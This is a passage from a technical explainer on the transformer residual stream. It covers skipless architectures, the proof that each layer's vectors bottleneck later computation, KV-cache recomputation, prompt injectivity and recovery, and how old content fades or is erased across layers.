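where C is the value of A at the start of training. The last two terms initially cancel, so each token reads only itself. They then turned to the value and output matrices. In a standard pre-norm transformer, the stream is large compared with what each sublayer adds, and this has an effect similar to making smaller updates to the sublayer's weights. They imitated it by keeping the two matrices close to their initial values. With random orthogonal initial matrices, this restored much of the speed. With identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, the skipless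 attention blocks essentially matched the standard design step for step.

They even obtained a slightly lower loss by fixing almost all of these matrices at the identity than by training them (1.178 compared with 1.194). When the matrices were free to change, most of them moved towards the identity anyway. He and Hofmann concluded that restricting the updates "replicates the effects of the attention sub-block skip connection". With the matrices fixed at the identity, the output of attention at token i is

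$$\alpha\,N(x_i) + \sum_{j\le i}(\beta A_{ij}-\gamma C_{ij})\,N(x_j)$$

The first term is a scaled copy of the token's own normalised vector. Attention therefore carries this vector forward, even though the model has no separate residual connection around attention.

The "dogs often" example works the same way. Suppose its head copies all three numbers instead of one, and gives "dogs" a weight of 0.8 and "often" a weight of 1. The output at "often" is 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0.8, 1, 0). Without a residual connection, the head has produced the same vector that the original toy model had after attention.

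### Why the MLP is harder

Attention can copy a vector exactly because it applies no nonlinear function between the value and output matrices. An MLP applies one between its weight matrices, and He and Hofmann found its residual connection harder to replace. Training was still much slower when they made the activation functions more linear.

Some mathematics helps to explain the difficulty. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU neurons can copy a number, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but those neurons are then unavailable for other work. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *$W_K, W_V$ is Probably All You Need*, worked out when an MLP can absorb its residual connection without any extra neurons. Write $W_1$ for the matrix that feeds the neurons and $W_2$ for the one that reads them out. Under mild conditions on these matrices, absorption is possible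 exactly when some subset J of the neurons satisfies

$$W_2[:,J]\,W_1[J,:] = -I$$

Without the ReLU, those neurons would compute −x. Flipping the sign of their inputs then supplies the copy of x that the residual connection would have added, because −ReLU(x) + x = −ReLU(−x). Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability zero, so an MLP with a residual connection and one of the same width without it generally compute different functions. The theorem covers only exact equality for a single block, so it doesn't rule out a skipless network that works equally well as a whole.

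He and Hofmann got around the problem by changing the layout. In their final design, attention and the MLP read the same input, and the layer adds their outputs together. They could then remove every explicit residual connection. But attention's output contains a copy of the input, so the layer computes

$$x_i^{\ell} = \alpha\,N(x_i^{\ell-1}) + \beta_{\mathrm{FF}}\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(N(x_i^{\ell-1})\big) + (\text{terms from attention})$$

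This design is again a running sum, with a normalisation step on the main path. It trained as fast per step as the standard design at both 18 and 72 layers. An encoder built this way averaged 78.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 78.9 for the standard design, and the difference was not statistically significant. All these models had between 100 and 300 million parameters. The results show that a transformer can work without separate residual connections. Because this design still has a path that copies older contents forwards, they don't show that a transformer can work without one.

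### Language models without the sum

More recent work keeps the ordinary layout of sublayers and relies on better initial weights. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2026) analysed the Jacobian of a skipless layer and derived an initialisation that recovers the stabilising effect of residual connections. Their models outperformed strong standard ones on dense prediction, in which a model labels the parts of an image. However, they tested the method on vision transformers, not language models, and later work by members of the same group reports that it works poorly beyond about 12 layers.

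Another proposal for image models, *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026), makes the attention matrix itself orthogonal, which prevents rank collapse. The method doesn't transfer to decoder-only language models, whose attention matrices have only zeros above the diagonal because tokens can't attend to later tokens. An orthogonal matrix with only zeros above the diagonal also has only zeros below it, so each token could attend only to itself.

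Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, did train skipless language models. These are decoder-only models with 24 layers in the style of Llama, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The method has three parts:

- **Initial weights.** The value and output matrices start out as orthogonal matrices whose product is about three times the identity, so attention initially averages the tokens' vectors without rotating them. The query and key matrices start out nearly equal, which tends to give a token a high score with itself. The MLP matrices are orthogonal as well.
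- **Optimiser.** The researchers replaced AdamW, the usual procedure for turning gradients into weight updates, with KL Shampoo. AdamW scales the update of each weight separately, whereas KL Shampoo takes the structure of the whole weight matrix into account.
- **Attention scores.** Each layer divides its scores by 1.1 more than the layer below, so the top layer's scores are about a tenth of their normal size. This makes attention less sharply focused in the upper layers.

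The initial weights and the optimiser are both essential. With standard initial weights, the loss stalled near 7.38. With orthogonal weights and AdamW, the best stable run reached only 6.48 after 20,000 steps, while the full recipe reached 2.67.

Ji and colleagues compared the skipless models with standard ones on eight multiple-choice tests of common-sense reasoning. All the models in this table were trained with KL Shampoo:

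| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| 194M parameters, standard | 0.452 | 0.392 |
| 194M parameters, skipless | 0.435 | 0.428 |
| 730M parameters, standard | 0.484 | 0.362 |
| 730M parameters, skipless | 0.457 | 0.456 |

The skipless models score 1.7 points lower than the standard models at 194 million parameters and 2.7 points lower at 730 million. Random guessing would score about 0.35, so the skipless model loses about a sixth of the standard model's advantage over guessing at the smaller size and about a fifth at the larger one. The researchers trained each model only once, so it's hard to tell whether the gap really grows with size.

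### Heavy-tailed activations

The last column of the table reflects a side effect of residual connections. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and data transfer, but it works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If most entries lie between −1 and 1 but one is 100, evenly spaced levels are about 0.4 apart, so the ordinary entries are rounded to only about five distinct values.

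Ji and colleagues measured this with excess kurtosis, which for a quantity v with mean μ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(v-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(v-\mu)^2]\big)^2}-3$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme. One experiment compared a standard model with a skipless model, which has no residual connections. Both had the same initialisation, optimiser, attention scaling and learning rate. By the end of training, the average excess kurtosis was 115.35 in the standard model and 0.01 in the skipless one.

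One proposed explanation for how residual connections preserve extreme values is that they add the old entries back unmixed. Without them, a dense orthogonal matrix spreads each entry over all the others, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. In a simplified analysis that assumes independent entries, this mixing reduces excess kurtosis by a factor on the order of d, the length of the vector.

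Removing the residual connections brought the figure close to zero, but the connections aren't the only cause. A standard model with ordinary initial weights reached 23,142 when trained with AdamW, compared with 186 when only the optimiser was changed to KL Shampoo.

These measurements fit the idea that the residual stream preserves what earlier sublayers wrote. But they describe the spread of values at each layer, and don't show that the same entries stay large from one layer to the next. They also don't measure how much information the vectors contain. Rotating a vector can remove its extreme entries without losing information, since reversing the rotation recovers the original vector.

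### Is the stream dispensable?

The results support the view that residual connections are a powerful training aid. The optimiser affects which weights training finds, but not what the network could compute with the best weights. In the standard 194-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW to KL Shampoo only changed accuracy from 0.449 to 0.452. In the skipless model, the choice of optimiser determined whether training worked. Reasonably good skipless language models of the same size therefore exist, but ordinary training fails to find them.

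For the same reason, the failures of unmodified skipless models are weak evidence that the stream is a memory. A model whose loss is stuck at 7.5 might lack a place to keep information, or it might have the capacity to pass information along but never have learned to. The remaining gap of two or three points in accuracy could also have either cause.

The successes don't show that the stream is unnecessary either. In He and Hofmann's models, the identity weights inside attention still copy each token's vector forwards. When they restored the residual connection, trainable value and output matrices did better than fixed ones, the opposite of the result without it. That would make sense if the identity weights had been serving the same function as the connection.

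Ji and colleagues' models are a stronger test, because their MLPs transform everything that passes through them. In their words, each layer "replaces the current representation by a newly mixed representation". If a verb depends on whether the subject of its sentence is plural, that information must still get from the embedding to the final vector through a long chain of sublayers, and each sublayer's output must contain whatever information later sublayers will use. The model therefore carries and uses information in its layer outputs, though each sublayer may encode it differently. Ji and colleagues measured accuracy and activation statistics, which don't show whether a probe fitted at one layer would still work several layers later.

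Even if a transformer with no skip connections or other copying path matched the standard design perfectly, it would show only that transformers can learn another way to process language. GPT-2 and Llama were trained with residual streams, and their sublayers may depend heavily on what the stream preserves. Finding out whether they do requires studying those trained models themselves.

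## What must pass through the stream

Architecture partly determines whether the residual stream carries information about a prompt, so a short proof can answer part of the question without any experiment. In a standard decoder-only transformer, anything a later layer does with the prompt must depend on the residual vectors just below it.

### The bottleneck

For a text of t tokens, write $X^{\ell}=(x_1^{\ell},\dots,x_t^{\ell})$ for the whole row of residual vectors after layer ℓ. Once the weights are fixed, $X^{\ell}$ determines everything that the layers above ℓ compute on this text:

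1. The attention block of layer ℓ+1 computes its queries, keys and values from the normalised vectors in $X^{\ell}$. It may also use the tokens' positions, which follow from their order in the row. Its output at each token is therefore a function of $X^{\ell}$.
2. Adding this output to $X^{\ell}$ gives the vectors halfway through the layer, so these are a function of $X^{\ell}$ too.
3. The MLP block uses only the halfway vectors, and the model adds its output to them. Hence $X^{\ell+1}=F_{\ell+1}(X^{\ell})$ for some fixed function $F_{\ell+1}$.
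4. Repeating the argument up to the top layer L gives $X^{L}=F_L(\cdots F_{\ell+1}(X^{\ell}))$. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last vector in $X^{L}$.

If two prompts produce the same row at any layer, they get the same prediction. So if changing "dogs" to "dog" changes the predicted verb, the two prompts must have different rows at every layer. Every row must therefore carry all the information about the prompt that affects the output.

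The bottleneck arises because each layer takes its input only from the layer below. The proof does not require sublayers to add to the stream instead of replacing it, so it also applies to the skipless models of Ji and colleagues, with each layer's outputs as the row. The proof fails for architectures where later layers can also read older vectors directly.

The complete state at a layer is the whole row of residual vectors. In the toy model, the embedding of "often" is (0, 1, 0) whether the text begins with "dog" or "dogs". At that stage, the information about whether the subject is singular or plural is in another column of the row, and attention has not yet moved it. The final token's vector determines the prediction by itself only after the last attention block. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 2,560 numbers per residual vector, the complete state for a 1,000-token prompt is 2.56 million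 numbers at each layer.

The proof also covers only the text so far. Each newly generated token starts from its embedding and must pass through the lower layers. Attention in each of those layers needs the earlier tokens' keys and values from that layer, and the model has no operation that computes them from $X^{\ell}$.

### The cache holds nothing extra

The software stores each layer's keys and values in a KV cache. Keys and values are linear projections of normalised residual vectors (also called "hidden states"), so the vectors entering a layer determine its part of the cache.

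Cached keys and values don't, in general, determine the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, the keys and values for one token at one layer contain 2,048 numbers, computed by linear maps from a normalised vector of 2,560. That vector can therefore vary along at least 512 dimensions without changing any key or value at that layer. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) points out that the top layer's output doesn't enter the cache, because no later layer computes keys and values from it.

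In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the residual vectors entering each layer of six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed the keys and values from these vectors, and the results matched the cache exactly in every layer with ordinary attention. Each model also generated the same 30 tokens when it recomputed everything at each step as when it used the cache, though recomputing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

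Gemma 3 4B was a partial exception. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens. In those layers, the recomputed values matched the cached ones exactly but the keys didn't, which Qasim and colleagues attribute to position codes that count from the start of the window. Running the model without a cache also bypassed the limits on what those layers attend to, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is chance level. These are faults in the recomputation, since the correct keys still depend only on residual vectors and positions.

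The same researchers also ran SmolLM2-135M on two prompts, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" At each of the 30 layers, they replaced the second prompt's residual vectors with the first's and let the model continue. It answered "Canberra" every time, and its output probabilities were identical to those of an ordinary run on the first prompt.

These exact zeros follow from the proof. Recomputing a key repeats the same operations on the same numbers, and once the whole row has been swapped, the rest of the computation is identical to the first prompt's run. The results would be the same with random weights, so they check the software but give no evidence about what the model has learned to keep in the stream. Replacing a single vector would be a different experiment. For example, swapping only the final token's vector at the embedding layer would change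 nothing, because both questions end in a question mark.

### Does one vector serve every layer?

Qasim and colleagues propose saving memory by storing residual vectors instead of keys and values. They write that "a single residual vector serves all L layers". For Gemma 3 4B, at two bytes per number, they report that one residual vector takes 5 KB, compared with 136 KB for a token's keys and values in all 34 layers.

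This is true only if the model reruns the layers in between. The keys and values at layer 20 come from the residual vector that enters layer 20, which differs from the one that enters layer 1. Saving the vector for every layer would take 34 × 5 = 170 KB, more than the cache. Saving only the lowest one means rerunning the attention and MLP blocks to get the others, which requires the whole row because attention mixes tokens at every layer.

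*AnchorKV* (2026) makes this trade explicit. Its method saves the rows entering a few chosen layers, computes keys and values directly at those layers, and replays the layers between them to get the rest. Applied to a 34-layer model with Gemma's vector size, and ignoring the complications of windowed attention, the method has these costs if the first saved row is the one entering layer 1:

| Rows saved | Memory per token | Layers to re-run |
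|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 KB | 33 |
| 2 | 10 KB | 32 |
| 17 | 85 KB | 17 |
| 34 | 170 KB | 0 |
| None (ordinary KV cache) | 136 KB | 0 |

Even the 5 KB in the first row is more than necessary, because the vectors entering layer 1 are the embeddings, which the model can look up from the tokens, and those take only a few bytes each. However, Qasim and colleagues' formula for the compute required counts only the projections from a residual vector to its keys and values, and leaves out the layers that would have to run first. Their accuracy tests did run every layer, so they support the claim that recomputation is exact, but not the claim that it takes little compute from a single saved vector.

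Sharing one residual vector between neighbouring layers may still be a good approximation. *BellowsKV* (2026) found that residual vectors in adjacent layers point in similar directions, while their keys and values have a cosine similarity close to zero. The layers use different projection matrices, so the redundancy is in the residual vectors rather than the cached keys and values.

### How much of the prompt gets through

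Because of the bottleneck, each row must carry at least whatever the model will go on to use. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a much stronger result, that different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors, which means that the last vector alone carries the whole prompt. Their theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components that are real-analytic. All 18 models in their survey have activation functions that qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof needs weights that separate a given pair of prompts, and these are easy to construct. If the prompts differ in their last token, the sublayers can be switched off, since the last vector is then the token's embedding plus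 its position. If they differ earlier, a single attention head can copy the first differing token's value to the end. There are finitely many pairs, so the weights that fail for at least one pair still form a set of measure zero. Gradient descent almost surely avoids this set because each step is an analytic function of the weights and is locally invertible almost everywhere, so it can't squash a region of possible weights into a set with no volume.

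Exceptions are easy to build by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. As Badger explains, language models are invertible only for inputs that are actual text. The theorem is that a finite set of prompts lands on distinct points, not that every possible input vector does. This is why the whole model can lose nothing about a prompt even though some of its parts lose information. RMSNorm, for instance, gives the same output for a vector and for twice that vector.

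Nikolaou and colleagues tested for collisions using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code. They counted two last-token vectors as colliding if the distance between them was below one millionth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. The researchers also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and still found no collisions.

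In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, yet the last vectors all stayed well apart, so they carried differences that had no effect on the predicted word.

### Finite precision

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, as in Llama 3.1 8B, has 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. The model accepts prompts far longer than that. These collisions may be impossible to find in practice, but they mean the theorem can't be literally true of the model as it runs on a computer.

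von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, studied how close real models come to a collision. He proved that if the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors is m, errors smaller than m/2 in each vector can't make them coincide, while larger errors can. He then took the last-token vectors of up to 100,000 texts and rounded them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no collisions at 8 bits per number and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Part of the reason may be extreme entries, since he set the rounding steps for each layer by its largest entry.

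He also found that distances between prompts grow in deeper layers mostly because the vectors get longer. The distances stay roughly level when divided by the vectors' average length. So the increase from 0.001 to 0.620 in Llama 3.1 8B isn't good evidence that deeper layers preserve the prompt better.

### Recovering the prompt

SIPIT, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, can try candidate tokens one position at a time because a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every 20-token prompt in the test, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

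GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials if every position's vector is available. If only the last vector is available, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it is difficult.

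### An encrypted message

An encrypted message is a good test of what these results prove. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so in Shannon's information theory, which ignores how much computation is needed, the two texts contain the same information about any question one might ask. But a reader with ordinary computing power can answer the question from the plain text and learns practically nothing from the encrypted text.

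They define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader may use:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The first term is the smallest prediction error achievable without seeing X, and the second is the smallest achievable after seeing X. Suppose Y is whether a message orders an attack, and both answers are equally likely. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which is one bit for both the plain and the encrypted text. If $\mathcal V$ contains only simple text classifiers, the formula might give nearly one bit for the plain text and nearly zero for the encrypted text. Decrypting the message then creates usable information, even though no computation can create Shannon information.

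Similarly, the last token's vector determines the prompt, but nobody has an efficient general way to recover the prompt from it. SIPIT resembles an attack on RSA without random padding. If a message is one of a few candidates, an eavesdropper can encrypt each with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext. The attack fails when there are too many candidates, and SIPIT's approach fails for the same reason when only the last vector is available.

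The comparison is imperfect, because training rewards a model for putting some information in a form that its later layers can use, whereas a cipher is designed to prevent this. But injectivity doesn't show which information that is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from residual vectors to output probabilities. So in exact arithmetic, even the list of next-token probabilities almost surely carries all the information in the prompt, though few people would call that list the model's memory.

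This is also a problem for using mutual information to decide where a model represents something. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defined probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a representation and a property such as a word's part of speech. One result of this approach is that representations encode exactly the same information about a task as the original sentences, which Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called "rather unintuitive" in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a code that assigns each sentence its own integer. This code would have the same mutual information with any property as a trained language model's vectors, but would be much less useful.

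If the last token's vector determines the prompt at every layer, its mutual information with any property of the prompt is the same at every layer, so mutual information can't single out a layer. A similar caution applies to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), which orders sublayer updates, hidden states and token probabilities by the information they carry. Under the idealised theorem and its extension, all three determine the prompt, so differences between them must come from how easily a method can extract the relevant information.

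Even a simple conversion can matter in practice. *When Hidden States Drift* studies small models that draft tokens for a larger model to check. The larger model's hidden states determine its keys and values, but the drafts were substantially better when the small model received the keys and values directly than when it had to learn to compute them from the hidden states.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". That's right, with the reservation about finite precision. But the theorem already holds for random initial weights, so an untrained model that produces gibberish carries its prompt as completely as a trained one that writes good English. The architecture is enough to establish that the stream carries information. Whether a given piece is also readable, persistent or used depends on the trained weights, so only experiments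 on trained models can settle that.

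## How long information lasts in the stream

A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to the stream without removing what is already there. If information that a sublayer wrote is missing at a later layer, the sublayers in between must have cancelled it or obscured it with their own outputs.

Suppose a sublayer has written (3, 0, 0), and the residual vector is now (3, 4, 0), with a length of 5. Later layers may add very little, which keeps the 3 roughly as prominent as it was. They may instead add large values to the other two coordinates, making the vector (3, 40, 30). The 3 is still there, but after normalisation it accounts for about 0.06 of the vector's length instead of 0.6. Or a later sublayer may write (−3, 0, 0) and cancel it.

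A sublayer with large enough weights can still read a value that is small compared with newer content, although those weights also amplify anything that overlaps with it. Cancelling a value permanently removes it from its original direction, but the information may remain in the stream because another sublayer could have copied it to a different direction first.

### Why old content fades

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the norm, or length, of residual vectors in several language models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. If a component stays the same while the whole vector grows, it becomes a smaller part of the normalised input to later sublayers. At this rate, its relative size halves about every 16 layers and falls to about a fifth over those 36 layers.

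This calculation assumes that no later layer refreshes the component. If a layer adds f to a residual vector x, the new length follows from

$$\lVert x+f\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+2\,x\cdot f+\lVert f\rVert^2$$

When f is perpendicular to x, the middle term is zero and all the growth comes from new content. When f is a scaled copy of x, say 0.045x, the vector also grows by 4.5%, but every component grows by the same proportion, so none fades relative to the rest. Heimersheim and Turner found that perpendicular outputs would give much less growth than they had measured, so part of the growth must be reinforcement. If each layer reinforced everything in the stream by 3% while the total grew by 4.5%, a component would keep half its relative size over 48 layers, instead of the eighth it would keep without reinforcement.

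The total length can also mislead because a few enormous entries may dominate it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that these entries stay roughly constant across inputs and so contribute little variation. If they cause the growth, normalisation shrinks all the prompt-dependent content by the same factor. Old features then do not become weaker relative to new ones, and larger weights can compensate for the shrinkage.

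Newer measurements confirm that the stream grows with depth, but not that it grows at a universal rate. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also reports an exponential trend across models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B the stream grows faster than the sublayers' outputs. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Old content should therefore fade more slowly through much of the second half of that model than it would if the stream grew at a constant rate.

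### Why the stream grows

Some growth is unavoidable, because adding unrelated vectors makes the sum longer. But Xiong and colleagues estimate that with random initial weights, the length grows roughly with the square root of depth, which is only about 1.2% per layer at layer 40. To sustain 4.5% growth per layer, the later layers of GPT2-XL have to write much larger vectors, even though normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size.

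Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways this could happen. The later layers' weights could be larger, or the normalised input could still contain something, such as the number of active features, that leads to larger outputs. Their evidence mostly supports larger weights. The attention heads' combined value and output matrices grow at about the same rate as attention's outputs. When they fed random normalised vectors to the MLPs, the outputs also grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. Random vectors are a poor substitute for real ones, though, because they activated about four times as many neurons.

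It is less clear why training would produce such weights. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured guess is that normalisation makes old content hard to cancel but easy to overshadow. Take an unwanted vector of length 10 in a stream of length 100, and one of length 20 in a stream of length 200. The normalised inputs can be identical, yet cancelling the vector requires an output of length 10 in one case and 20 in the other. A sublayer gives the same output for the same input, so it can't cancel both. On this view, the norm grows because each layer writes slightly larger content than the last, which makes all older content a smaller share of the stream without cancelling it.

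*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the growth as a natural result of layers whose outputs correlate with their input, and as a drawback because it reduces the effect of later layers. Those layers can learn to write larger vectors, but only to match the stream's average length, not its length at each token. Csordás and colleagues add that most training procedures discourage even that by penalising large weights. The forgetting account explains why GPT2-XL learned to keep up with the growth, but the measurements show only how the stream grows. To test whether the growth serves that purpose, researchers would need a model whose stream can't grow, to see whether old features then get in the way. Whatever its cause, dilution is one motive for replacing the single stream with other designs.

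### Cancellation in a four-layer model

Cancelling old content may be hard, but some models do it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and residual vectors of 512 numbers. To follow a component's output b through later residual vectors a, they used the projection ratio

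$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

This measure is 1 if the whole of b is present in a, and 0 if nothing remains along b's direction. It doesn't divide by the length of a, so new content in other directions leaves it unchanged. A fall towards zero therefore means cancellation.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through the second layer. After attention in the third layer, it fell to a median of 0.12 over 300 text samples. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

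To test whether the six heads wrote in that direction regardless of what the stream contained, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the vectors that the six heads used to compute their values, without changing the stream itself. The ratio after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to the early head's output when they removed it.

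This looks like a memory that the model clears after use, because the second layer could have read the vector before it disappeared. But the experiments only test whether the vector is written and removed, not whether the second layer reads it, and they cover one head in one small model.

Erasure is also a problem for direct logit attribution, the method that split the score for "bark" by source, because the method treats each component's output as if it reached the top of the stream intact. If an early head appears to add 3 to a token's score and later heads cancel 2.7 of it, the method lists two large, opposite effects, although they add up to only 0.3. In gelu-4l, the apparent contributions of the early head and the six erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled 61% of what the early head seemed to add.

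Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts whose likely next token aligned with the early head's output. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method attributes to the head a preference for "bottom" over "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text didn't change this attribution, so the head can't have been using the prompt to favour "bottom". The same replacement severely changed the results for other heads with high scores. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, and checking attributions with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with its value from another prompt and measures the effect on the output.

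### Erasing and rewriting in larger models

For Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream. A negative value means the output points partly against the stream. The values were mostly positive in the earliest layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half, and switched sharply to positive around the middle. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same switch in twelve Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model on three sets of questions, and the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way through the layers in 35 of the 36 measurements.

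The negative values are compatible with norm growth, because a layer can remove old content while lengthening the vector. Adding (−1, 5) to (10, 0), for example, gives (9, 5), which cuts the old component by a tenth but increases the length from 10 to 10.3. The values are weaker evidence of erasure than the gelu-4l experiments, because they come from comparing each output with the whole residual vector, which doesn't identify any feature that disappeared. Csordás and colleagues also caution that new features written by the same layer don't show up in the measure, and that features may share directions.

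*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of a vector's direction survives to the top of a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the layers kept as much as eight tenths. The bottom two layers erased the input token from the directions that correspond to vocabulary words and stored it elsewhere.

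Oskin also found that about three quarters of what each layer adds is a fixed linear function of the residual vector it received. If that part is Mx, a vector w already in the stream becomes w + Mw. The new vector may point in a quite different direction, but no information is lost as long as the matrix I + M is invertible. So the low survival of early directions is evidence that the information doesn't persist in the same direction, but not that the stream has lost it.

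### Evidence that features persist

In the middle layers of the same model, the stream preserves vectors well enough to pass a signal along an arbitrary direction. Oskin installed an attention head that marks a token and a neuron two layers above it that reads the mark, and the two worked together. This shows that the stream can carry a signal over a short distance, but not that a model's learned features use it that way.

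*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traced learned features from layer to layer using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned list. The study removed one feature at a time and recorded which features weakened or strengthened at the next layer. For the text "Copyright (C", it found chains of features that ran through several layers and concerned parentheses, words starting with C, and acronyms. One chain spanned almost the whole model, but none of the strong chains began at the embedding.

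Removing the parenthesis chain on a different prompt lowered the probability of a closing bracket from 42.2% to about zero, while removing an arbitrary chain of the same size lowered it by only 3 percentage points. But keeping only the features in a chain and removing all the others ruined the output, and removing chains on random text had apparently random effects. The results suggest that some information lasts for many layers and affects the prediction. They don't establish that it keeps the same direction, because each layer had its own autoencoder.

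In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the vectors from every layer. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for a single token most were active at only one, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance of a feature's layer for a single token was about 1% to 10% of its variance across tokens. Applying a learned linear translation at each layer, to allow for features changing direction, made only a modest difference.

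This is evidence against features staying unchanged in the stream, but the method may underestimate how long they last. The default autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features of each rescaled vector. A feature could keep its original size in the stream and still drop out of the top 32 as newer features exceed it. Lawson and colleagues' result doesn't show whether features drop out this way or are cancelled.

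Individual entries of the vector look more stable. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded all 4,096 entries at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, before each attention and MLP block. Over 1,000 texts, the correlation between an entry's values from one recording point to the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it increased in later ones. We would expect this continuity when each sublayer adds a small vector to a large one, and it doesn't show that values persist across many layers. If every step had a correlation of 0.95 and the changes were independent, the correlation across all 63 steps would be 0.95⁶³, or about 0.04.

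They also found that the mutual information between an entry's neighbouring values fell sharply in the early layers. They attribute this to the model spreading information over more dimensions. For normally distributed values, mutual information rises with correlation, so the opposite trends in the two measures must come from the shape of the distributions or from the method of estimation.

### Turning the stream or reinforcing it

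Shwai He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update into a part parallel to the incoming vector and a part perpendicular to it:

$$x+f=(1+\alpha)\,x+f_\perp$$

The parallel part scales everything in x by the same factor, and the perpendicular part changes its direction. In the models examined, the parallel part was substantial. A positive α helps old content keep its share of the stream, so one might expect models to depend on it.

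To find out, they rescaled each part in Qwen3-1.7B without retraining. Removing the perpendicular parts raised perplexity by tens of thousands for attention and by millions for the MLPs. Removing the parallel part of attention's output lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 59.2%. The model was more sensitive to changes in the MLPs' parallel parts.

Shwai He and colleagues also trained models from scratch without the parallel part of attention's output. Average accuracy on six tests was 0.3 points higher than with the standard design at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.7 points higher at 2.7 billion. Models therefore seem to work without attention reinforcing the whole stream. But attention could still have refreshed particular features in these models, because an update can strengthen one component while being perpendicular to the whole vector.

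### Deleting and swapping layers

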